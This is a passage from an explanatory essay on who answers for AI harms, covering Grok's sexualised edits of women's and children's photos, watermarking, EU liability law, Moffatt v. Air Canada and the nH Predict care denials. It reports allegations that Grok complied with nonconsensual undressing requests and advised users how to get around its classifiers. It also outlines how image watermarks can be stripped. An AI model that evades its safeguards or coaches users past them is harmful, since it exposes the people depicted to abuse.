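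On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States* reports their claims that the companies put growth ahead of safety, promoted sexualised image generation commercially and cut the team testing Grok's safeguards to two or three people. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Oregon's attorney general as saying that the missing safety measures were "considered a feature, not a bug". No court has ruled on these allegations. SpaceX says it has zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and has strengthened Grok's protections.

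The case against neutrality holds even if the states are wrong about motives. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that the design of a thing can settle a question of power before anyone uses it. Later scholars have disputed his most famous example, that the planner Robert Moses built road bridges on Long Island too low for buses, which kept out poor and Black New Yorkers who had no cars. His example of the mechanical tomato harvester is more useful here. Researchers in California developed a machine that cut the cost of picking tomatoes but was so large and expensive that it suited only big farms. By Winner's account, the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, without anyone having to plot against the small farmers.

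Putting an image editor into the replies on a social network likewise gave some people power over others. A stranger could now alter a woman's photograph in public, and she had no way to refuse in advance. This was true before anyone typed a request, and it would have been true even if every engineer at xAI had meant well.

Winner also argued that some technologies practically require a particular political arrangement. He thought the atomic bomb, for example, requires a strict chain of command. Grok isn't such a technology. The drop in mid-January suggests that an image generator can exist without producing images that undress strangers, so the company can't claim that the harm was inherent in the technology.

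### Tools, systems and institutions

Ivan Illich, a social critic who died in 2002, came to think that "tool" was the wrong word for much modern technology. In his sense, a tool is separate from its user, who can pick it up and put it down, whereas a system absorbs its users, who have to adapt to it and can't leave it at will. L. M. Sacasas, who writes the newsletter *The Convivial Society*, uses this distinction to question whether people are really separate from digital technology and free to use it as they please.

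The distinction suits the Grok case because calling AI a tool accounts only for the person using it. A woman whose photograph Grok altered wasn't the one using it, so she couldn't protect herself by stopping. She could stop posting pictures of herself, but friends might still post them. In that sense she was inside the system whether or not she had ever used a chatbot.

But the word "system" can make a harm seem to come from everywhere, so that nobody in particular has to answer for it. Rehak's complaint about the word "agent" applies here too. Someone at the company decided that Grok would publish its edits as replies, and blaming "the system" can hide that person's responsibility.

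In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), the American law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue more broadly that AI damages courts, universities, the press and other civic institutions. These institutions depend on people building expertise, arguing over decisions and dealing with one another, while AI systems erode expertise, cut short debate over decisions and isolate people. On this view, the word "tool" hides the damage because it directs attention to one person's task, which may well go better with AI, rather than to the institution, which gradually stops working.

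The Grok episode gives some reason to look beyond individual uses of AI. AI Forensics found that 6% of the images in its sample depicted public figures, more than 350 people in all, and that a third of them were politicians. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked four men and 46 women, about one in six of the female members, to deepfake pornography. That count is broad. The searches found manipulated images that were still online for only eight members, all of them women, while other cases involved old search results or a page that advertised an undressing app beside a politician's biography. If such treatment drives women out of politics, it harms parliaments in a way that counting individual images would not show. But neither study measured whether anyone left, and the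 episode is far from enough to support Hartzog and Silbey's prediction that AI will destroy institutions.

### What users still answer for

None of this excuses the users. A man who asks for a picture of his colleague without her clothes knows what he is asking for, and if only the company had to answer for it, he could simply try another generator. The best reply to the critics of neutrality is that user responsibility is real and that the law can add duties about design to it. People already accept this elsewhere. A drunk driver is to blame for a crash, and the carmaker still has to fit working brakes. Blame isn't a fixed sum in which the company's share reduces the user's. (Compensation may be, and who pays depends on rules such as product liability.)

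This reply keeps what is true in the claim that AI is a tool, but not the conclusion xAI wanted to draw from it. Under xAI's terms, users "own and are responsible for" what Grok produces, and in July 2026 the company sued an American man, alleging that he had used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. The terms and the lawsuit can both be legitimate, but neither explains why Grok complied.

Jess Asato, a Labour member of parliament, is suing the company in a British court over sexualised pictures that people made of her with Grok. One video showed someone drugging her with chloroform in preparation for a sexual assault. As Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's AI subsidiary rejects liability in UK lawmaker’s lawsuit* reports, the company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, argues that it did not breach her data protection rights, partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant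 users' prompts". Asato replies that the company admits rewriting users' requests to add graphic details. If she is right, the company determined part of what the image model received.

A fair objection to design duties is that software can't detect consent. Two identical photographs may show a swimwear model who wants a new picture for her portfolio and a schoolteacher who would be horrified. A filter must either block both, which frustrates the model, or permit both, which harms the teacher. People who make the provenance argument rightly emphasise this lack of context. But the objection doesn't help the company much, because users in Reuters' tests told Grok that the people had not agreed, and it made the images anyway. Requests concerning children don't raise a question of consent at all.

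The company's current description of its safeguards also suggests that the duty is practical to meet. It told the two states that automated classifiers (programs that sort material into categories) screen prompts and review Grok's outputs before harm occurs. Virginia alleges that people can still get around them, and that the chatbot sometimes advised users how to do so. Even so, the company can hardly claim that what users type is entirely outside its control.

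### When everyone knows the origin

The provenance argument's concern about unknown origins hardly applies to the images on X. Grok posted them under its own name, in public conversations where people had asked for them, so readers could usually see which system had made an image, when, and at whose request. The public rarely gets a better record of an AI output, and the harm happened anyway. On 5 January, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" about a picture of herself, and a label saying that AI had made it would have given her no new information.

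The company removed some of the images of Asato, including the video, for breaking its terms. Its lawyers argue that reasonable people would understand the others to be AI-generated and implausible, so she has no reasonable expectation of privacy. If the court agrees, clearer labels could help protect a company from lawsuits without helping the woman depicted.

Everybody could name the company behind Grok, but accountability was scarcer. In the Harvard group's terms, Grok was a pit bull, a dangerous animal with a known owner. Governments reacted quickly at first. France opened an investigation on 2 January. India gave X 72 hours to report what it had done, according to Gulf News' *Musk says users, not Grok, are liable*. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 12 January,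 and California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January.

Regulators have taken much longer to reach findings. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a case on 12 January and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, and it had still not decided whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that X had broken them. In December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still described the European Commission's investigation as a test of whether Europe can enforce its existing rules.

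Some records that matter for holding somebody accountable were missing. The DSA requires X to assess the risks of its features. AI Forensics found that X's reports acknowledged generative AI as a significant source of risk but did not name Grok. The Commission, through its order to keep documents, is trying to secure evidence of what people at the company knew and decided, which no label on an image could provide.

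Companies in the United States report suspected child exploitation to a national clearing house, which passes the reports to the police. Oregon alleges that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports, but that fewer than 13,500 were initially usable and the rest lacked basic information such as a location. A company that says its users must face the consequences has a particular duty to keep the records the police need to find them.

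It is also much harder to trace where an image came from outside X. Three teenagers in Tennessee are suing over Grok images. Abusers had made illegal pictures of one of them from yearbook and homecoming photographs and spread them online. Grok's app and website let people generate sexual content in private, and if someone saves a picture there and sends it round a school, Grok's name no longer appears above it. Marking the file could help in that situation.

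### How marks work and how they get lost

Signed metadata is information attached to an image file. The main standard is Content Credentials, maintained by a coalition of technology and media companies. When a generator makes an image, it calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It then records the hash, what made the image and when, and signs this record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the image hasn't changed since. The signature shows who signed the record, but not whether the person pictured consented to the image.

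This record is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, many platforms strip metadata when they compress an upload, and anyone can remove the record in seconds.

A watermark is part of the image itself. In a simple version, the generator uses a secret key to produce a random pattern of plus and minus signs, one for each pixel, then raises or lowers each pixel's brightness by a tiny amount, *a*, according to its sign. To check an image, a detector multiplies each pixel's difference from the average brightness by its sign in the pattern and averages the results. The average is near *a* if the image is marked and near zero if it isn't. The random error is about *s*/√*N*, where *s* is the typical variation in brightness and *N* is the number of pixels. With a million pixels and a variation of 50 units, the error is 0.05, so a change of one unit, which nobody would notice, is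 20 times the error.

Modern watermarks, such as Google's SynthID, use neural networks instead of a fixed pattern, but they also spread a faint signal over the whole image, which is why they can survive a screenshot. Cropping or resizing misaligns a simple fixed pattern with the detector, but better designs allow for this. A more serious attack adds noise to the image and uses a second AI model to clean it up, which keeps the scene but replaces the fine detail that held the signal. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* shows that this works against a broad class of invisible watermarks. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can also usually switch the watermark off.

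Marks that survive are useful only if platforms read them and tell people. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave users any indication that it wasn't real, and it put the notice in the video's description. An audit that the newsletter Indicator published the same month found that platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of just over 500 test posts. These tests are a year old and some platforms may have improved, but the testers made no effort to remove the marks, which an abuser might do.

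### What European law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial, with lighter rules for evidently artistic or satirical work. These duties began to apply in August 2026, with extra time for providers to mark output from generators that were already on the market.

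Article 50 would have changed little about the Grok episode. The Act defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. So a man who alters a photograph of his neighbour to show her undressed, for his own amusement, has no duty under Article 50 to disclose that it is fake. X might count as a deployer when Grok's account publishes the image. It would then have to disclose that the image is fake, but the image would still show the woman undressed.

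Since 2 December 2026, a newer EU rule has banned anyone from selling, putting into service or using in the EU an AI system that generates sexually explicit or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The rule also affects general-purpose generators. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that providers may not put a system on the market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen says that removing such content afterwards, or being transparent about it, "is not nearly enough".

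This design duty applies before any user has done anything, and the claim that AI is neutral would rule out such a duty. It also conflicts with the idea that provenance should come first, because the law forbids the capability itself, however well the provider documents it.

A day after the EU's ban on AI "nudification" began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but Shultz and colleagues had already warned that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside Europe, while the EU's strongest duties apply to the largest platforms. They want app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to have duties as well. The Commission has begun by asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta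 what they are doing to keep such apps from spreading, presumably because these companies are easier to find than the small sites.

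## Air Canada's chatbot and the law of who pays

xAI blamed the people who used Grok. In a much smaller dispute, Air Canada came close to blaming the chatbot.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Its chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare if they applied within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The answer linked to another page of the website, where the rule was that passengers could not claim the fare after travelling. Moffatt paid full price, applied for the reduced fare on 17 November and spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air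 Canada still refused the refund.

Moffatt went without a lawyer to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. According to the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean, in his words rather than the airline's, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument remarkable and replied that a chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website".

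To win, Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, roughly a careless false statement that costs somebody money. It has five parts:

1. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care. Rivers found that it did, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own webpage contradicted it.
3. The airline was negligent in making it. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that it couldn't say why customers should check one part of its website against another.
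4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, having no reason to think that one page was right and another wrong.
5. Relying on it caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Two addition errors in the decision seem to have cost Moffatt $20. The fares Moffatt paid add up to $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the reduced outbound fare adds up to $464.23, not $474.23.

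### What the airline never had to explain

The decision supports one sense of the tool claim, that responsibility stays with people (or here, a company). Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the airline's service, so the airline had to pay. But he could have reached the same result by treating the chatbot as an agent. Employers are generally liable for what their staff carelessly tell customers, so Air Canada would probably have lost if a call centre worker had given the same answer. The case doesn't support the idea that AI is neutral until somebody uses it, since all Moffatt did was ask a question.

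The decision is more awkward for the provenance argument, because Air Canada had to pay even though nobody established how the chatbot's false sentence arose. The airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the sentence may have come from a language model or from a script that an employee wrote and forgot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the lawyer Barry Sookman describes the decision as an incremental step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools, though nothing in the decision shows that this chatbot wasn't pre-programmed.

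Moffatt did have one important record, a screenshot. So the premise that accountability requires provenance is too broad, but somebody must still be able to show what the system produced and whose system it was. Moffatt got money but no explanation, and compensation is only part of accountability.

Evidence of the bereavement fare was also missing. Moffatt said that an employee had quoted him about $380 each way. Air Canada disputed this but produced no evidence of the real fare, although it was best placed to do so. Rivers therefore drew an "adverse inference", meaning that he assumed the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted the $380 figure.

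This case offers only limited support for broader conclusions. Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. It was also an easy case, with one company, one website and a loss that was simple to calculate from two tickets.

### The responsibility gap and liability without blame

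In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn break the usual link between control and responsibility. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can know how it will behave. But a machine that keeps learning in use can change the rules it acts on, so neither of them can predict what it will do. Matthias thought it unjust to hold people responsible for behaviour they could not foresee or control. So society, he argued, would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

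Language models that stop learning on release are still hard to predict. One reply to Matthias is that he asks people to foresee too much. Air Canada may have been unable to predict the exact sentence its chatbot wrote, but it could predict that a chatbot would sometimes get a fare rule wrong. Similarly, the owner of an aggressive dog can be responsible for a bite without knowing in advance whom the dog will bite.

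This reply is weaker when the kind of harm is also new. A better answer then is that a court can make someone pay without blaming them. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for certain harms however careful it was, so the victim doesn't have to show carelessness, as they would under fault-based liability. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 does something similar for self-driving cars. If a car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

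Suppose a company runs 10,000 robot lawnmowers steered by an AI model. Each year they injure ten people, at an average cost of €40,000, so the total harm is €400,000. A better sensor would cost the company €150,000 a year and prevent six of the injuries, saving €240,000, so a careful company would fit it. If the company doesn't, under fault-based liability it pays for the six injuries the sensor would have prevented, provided the victims can prove it was careless. Under strict liability, the company pays for every injury that occurs.

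| The company's yearly cost | Without the sensor | With the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based, all six victims can prove carelessness | €240,000 | €150,000 |
| Fault-based, only three can prove it | €120,000 | €150,000 |
| Strict | €400,000 | €310,000 |

When every victim can prove carelessness, both rules give the company a reason to fit the sensor. Under the fault-based rule, the four people whom the mowers still injure bear €160,000 in losses, while under strict liability the company pays them and can recover the money by charging €16 a year more per mower. When only half of the six can prove carelessness, the fault-based rule makes it cheaper to leave the sensor out. Records matter most in this case, because a company that can hide its design decisions saves money under a fault-based rule but has much less to gain from hiding them under strict liability.

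Strict liability doesn't entirely close Matthias's gap, because someone can owe compensation without deserving blame. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher called what remains a "retribution gap". People harmed by a machine may want a guilty person punished when nobody is guilty, and may then pick a scapegoat. I doubt this matters much for a passenger owed $650, but it matters much more when somebody has died.

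### What European law changes, and what it leaves out

The European Union has moved AI closer to strict liability with its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The directive replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. According to a European Parliament summary, it extends the definition of "product" to software, which settles an old doubt about whether something intangible could count. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, lists AI systems and software as a service among the products it covers.

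Claimants don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but Mondaq's *Defective by Design* points out that they must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive is therefore less strict than the rule in the lawnmower example, because someone injured by a mower with the better sensor might fail to prove a defect. But courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release when they judge its safety, so a manufacturer can't escape liability simply by saying that the machine taught itself.

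The directive also lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. Stone, Zogby and Castro note in *EU Publishes New Product Liability Directive* that courts will presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

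Rivers did much the same with the $380 fare. Under these rules, missing records can cause a manufacturer to lose, whereas the provenance argument holds that they leave nobody answerable for a harm. The rules therefore give companies an incentive to keep good records without making records a condition of building anything. That incentive is limited, though, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has. A company that never recorded its tests may have nothing to hand over, and the claimant would then have to rely on one of the other presumptions.

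A bigger limitation is that the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not count on their own, so neither Moffatt nor the nurse whom the bank refused a loan could have used it. Part of Matthias's gap also remains, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence.

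A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped the nurse. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for fault-based claims under national law. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* says its purpose was to set common rules on disclosing information and on the burden of proof. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. Opponents had argued that the Product Liability Directive and the AI Act were enough. Axel Voss, who was leading the European Parliament's work on the proposal, replied that the withdrawal would create legal uncertainty and benefit the largest technology companies. He has a point about losses like the nurse's, because neither of the other two laws gives her a simple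 way to claim compensation.

### American claims over deaths

In the United States, families have brought product liability claims against chatbot companies under state law. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to the app's chatbots. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' words were constitutionally protected speech.

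This was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so her case produced no verdict on whether the design was defective.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility. Its reply in November 2025 resembled xAI's defence of Grok in attributing the harm at least partly to misuse of the product. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged Adam many times to seek help. Misuse is a serious defence when nobody could have expected it, but it is harder to accept here because a company that offers a chatbot to millions of people can expect some of them to be teenagers in distress.

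The Raines had a record of the output in their son's conversations. They still needed evidence from the company of what its staff knew about the risk and why they designed the product as they did.

### Companies without people

Another way to find somebody to pay is to make the AI system a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and be sued. *Personalidad jurídica e Inteligencia Artificial* (Pérez Escolar, 2025) explains that supporters wanted to make compensation easier, and that the EU has discarded the idea for now. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

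Argentina has gone furthest in the other direction. In June 2026 President Javier Milei proposed a "non-human corporation" in the Financial Times. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that AI agents or robots would operate it, and that human shareholders would be optional. The draft law, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), is less radical in its general rules, since Article 1 still requires one or more persons to contribute to a company. Article 14 creates the "automated company", which does its ordinary business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no staff. Its name must include the word "Automatizada", and it is liable with its own assets for harm that its systems cause. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* makes clear that the legal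 person is the company, not the program.

Those assets may run out, and Article 18 limits the owners' liability to the money they have promised to contribute. Article 24 also allows one single-owner company to own another, so the people who profit could be several companies removed from the one liable for the harm. Article 3 lets a court look behind a company only in exceptional cases, when someone uses it to frustrate other people's rights.

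The draft has stricter rules for decentralised autonomous organisations, companies that run on shared digital ledgers. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that these must have a human representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation. The article also describes a public argument over the plan, in which Harari objected that removing a clearly accountable human creates the kind of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. Milei replied that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because the authorities would have a named entity to pursue.

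Milei is right that a name helps. An automated company would be on a public register and declare its use of AI in its title, while many AI agents now have no such identification. But a victim who knows which company caused the harm may still find that it has no money. Harari's objection has a weakness too, because ordinary company law already protects shareholders from most of a company's debts. An automated company would differ in having no managers or staff who fear dismissal, prosecution or disgrace.

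The government has since retreated. On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads its bloc in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). It isn't clear whether this person must be human. El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* reports that the new text will require identifiable humans, but Bullrich also spoke of putting at least one "persona jurídica", a legal entity, on the managing body. If another company can fill that role, it too may have no money to pay the victim. iProfesional later reported that the bill was still before the Senate and its text could change again.

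### Where liability fails

A rule about who pays only works if there is someone to sue, and nobody can identify the operators of some AI agents. The Product Liability Directive partly solves this problem for ordinary goods, such as a lawnmower from a shop, because a distributor that can't name the manufacturer or another responsible supplier may have to pay instead. But an agent that somebody runs anonymously from a home computer may have no distributor.

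A known defendant may be unable to pay. A small company with €200,000 in assets might run an AI agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing €5 million of harm. The expected harm is €50,000 a year, so a safeguard that removes the risk for €10,000 a year is worth buying. But the company can't lose more than €200,000, so its expected loss is only €2,000 a year. It saves €8,000 a year on average by going without the safeguard, even under strict liability and with perfect records. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance can help, because an insurer with €5 million at stake has reason to insist on the safeguard, provided it can estimate the risk.

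Some harms are too large for any company or insurer to cover. If an AI system helped cause a disaster that killed a million people, its developer could not compensate the victims' families. A far smaller disaster would also bankrupt the developer, so the prospect of bankruptcy gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts impose punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to an uninsurable catastrophe, so that developers would pay for the risk in advance. This works only if near misses happen first, somebody sues over them, and a court can estimate how much worse things could have been.

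## The nH Predict care estimates and decisions nobody owns

When an American health insurer stops paying for an old person's nursing care, it can be hard to establish who made the decision, even though the insurer itself is easy to find and can usually afford to pay.

Medicare is US public health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. About half of those eligible choose a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private insurer runs with public money. Many of these insurers hired NaviHealth, a company that manages care after a hospital stay. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will need that care.

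### Frances Walter's 17 days

In June 2019 Frances Walter, who was 85, was in a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. Drawing on records of her case, Ross and Herman (2023) report in a series for the medical news site STAT that NaviHealth repeatedly cited the estimate when assessing whether she still qualified for care. Two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director cited it again while asserting that she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying.

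Walter lived alone. According to her medical notes, her pain was at the top of the scale, and she couldn't dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. She spent her life savings on care while she fought the decision. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment. Security Health Plan declined to discuss her case, citing privacy law.

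A NaviHealth case manager enters the patient's diagnosis and other medical problems and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software then looks for similar people in a database of six million earlier patients and calculates an expected length of stay and a target discharge date.

Even an excellent estimate of this kind describes a group. If 16.6 days was the median for patients like Walter, about half of them needed longer. An insurer that stopped paying for all of them on day 17 would be wrong about that half, who would also tend to be the sickest.

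NaviHealth said that nobody used nH Predict to decide coverage. It described the software as a guide that helped staff tell families and nursing homes what care a patient might need, and said that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. UnitedHealth Group, which bought NaviHealth in May 2020, added that medical directors make every decision to refuse coverage. Many people would accept this version of the claim that AI is just a tool, in which the software makes an estimate and a doctor makes the decision and is responsible for it.

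### How a guide becomes a deadline

One test of that description is whether a different estimate would have changed the outcome. If nH Predict had given Walter 30 days, it seems unlikely that anyone would have stopped her payments on day 17, when she couldn't get to the toilet alone. If that's right, the estimate largely settled the result, although a doctor approved it.

An estimate can gain this influence without anyone ordering doctors to obey it. Ross and Herman found that NaviHealth told its staff to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date projected, so the estimate determined when someone would next ask whether the patient should go home. In a training document, NaviHealth also told case managers that if a nurse thought a patient was unsafe to leave, they should point out that the projection came from comparable patients around the country and ask, "Why would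 this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. But it also meant that only departures from the estimate needed justification, which the nursing home had to provide.

Internal documents show that in 2022 NaviHealth wanted case managers to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the days the software projected, and in 2023 within less than 1%. Under the 2023 target, if the software projected 100 days in total for ten patients, they could stay no more than 101 days between them. Former employees said they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target. NaviHealth replied that the 1% figure was based on company-wide data, was one of several measures, and did not apply to the care of any individual patient. These targets came years after Walter's denial, so they can't explain it.

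That reply makes sense for the company but not for a single case manager. STAT interviewed one who had 27 patients. Suppose the software predicts 17 days for each patient, the estimates are right on average, and patients typically need about five days more or less than predicted. The predicted total is 459 days, and the target allows fewer than five extra. Chance alone would move the total by about 26 days in either direction, so a manager who did everything right would still miss the target about 43% of the time. These differences average out over hundreds of thousands of patients but not over 27, so the surest way for one manager to meet the target is to end some stays early.

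Several former employees found the software useful and objected only to how managers applied it. One said it had been a tool for anticipating how long a patient would stay, and then became "a tool that you'd better make it happen or there's consequences". The program did much the same thing before and after, so whether it was just a tool depended on how the organisation used it.

### What is alleged and what a court has found

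A much larger case than Walter's is under way against UnitedHealth. The first patient named in the complaint, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth admits that it covered his nursing home care from 1 to 20 July. The patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that he was still too weak to go home, and that his family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

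The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and knew that it had a "90% error rate". That figure is doubtful because it comes from an allegation that patients overturn over 90% of denials through certain kinds of appeal, and people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but for that number it cites a study of a different type of insurance. A more basic weakness is that its accounts of the patients include no nH Predict estimates. The complaint alleges that employees refused requests for the reports because the information was proprietary, which may explain the omission.

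Some evidence suggests a wider change. A submission to the North Dakota Legislature (2025) cites a US Senate subcommittee's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The subcommittee linked the rise to nH Predict, but stricter managers could have caused much of it even without that software.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies that the software replaced doctors and denies the allegations about the 1% target and discipline. Since NaviHealth had already described the target to STAT, the denial presumably concerns how the company used it. The answer also argues that the patients' injuries, if any, were due at least partly to "the negligence or fault of the Plaintiffs themselves". This defence is often routine, but it is strange to raise it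 against people who were in nursing homes because they couldn't look after themselves.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims and let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. Judge John Tunheim had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so he did not rule on whether they were. The two claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about care. A court can decide whether the company kept that promise, but it can't use state law to decide whether relying on nH Predict was reasonable, because federal Medicare law already governs how insurers decide coverage.

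So the case now depends on whether people made the decisions, which is close to asking whether nH Predict was just a tool. The company's files probably contain the answer. On 9 March 2026, a federal court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about its claims process (ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*). Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, trace that order to the promise that clinicians would decide. Hilton (2026) reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that the company had until the end of April to produce tens of thousands of documents.

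No judge has yet allowed the patients to sue on behalf of everyone in their position. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives their lawyers until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Automation bias and the nearest human

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated aid over other evidence. People may miss a problem because the aid doesn't flag it, or follow the aid's advice when other information shows the advice is wrong. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid monitored the instruments less well than people without one.

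Automation bias might explain why a medical director cited 16.6 days for a woman in Walter's condition, but it doesn't explain the behaviour of the case managers, who often thought the estimates were wrong. Some said so in internal messages. Ross and Herman report that physician reviewers overruled staff who had recommended more care, including for patients who still needed antibiotics through a drip. A supervisor told employees that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said it trained reviewers to read every document and wasn't aware of the complaints. Teaching staff to be more sceptical of software is a sensible remedy for automation bias, but it would do little for people who are already sceptical and fear losing their jobs.

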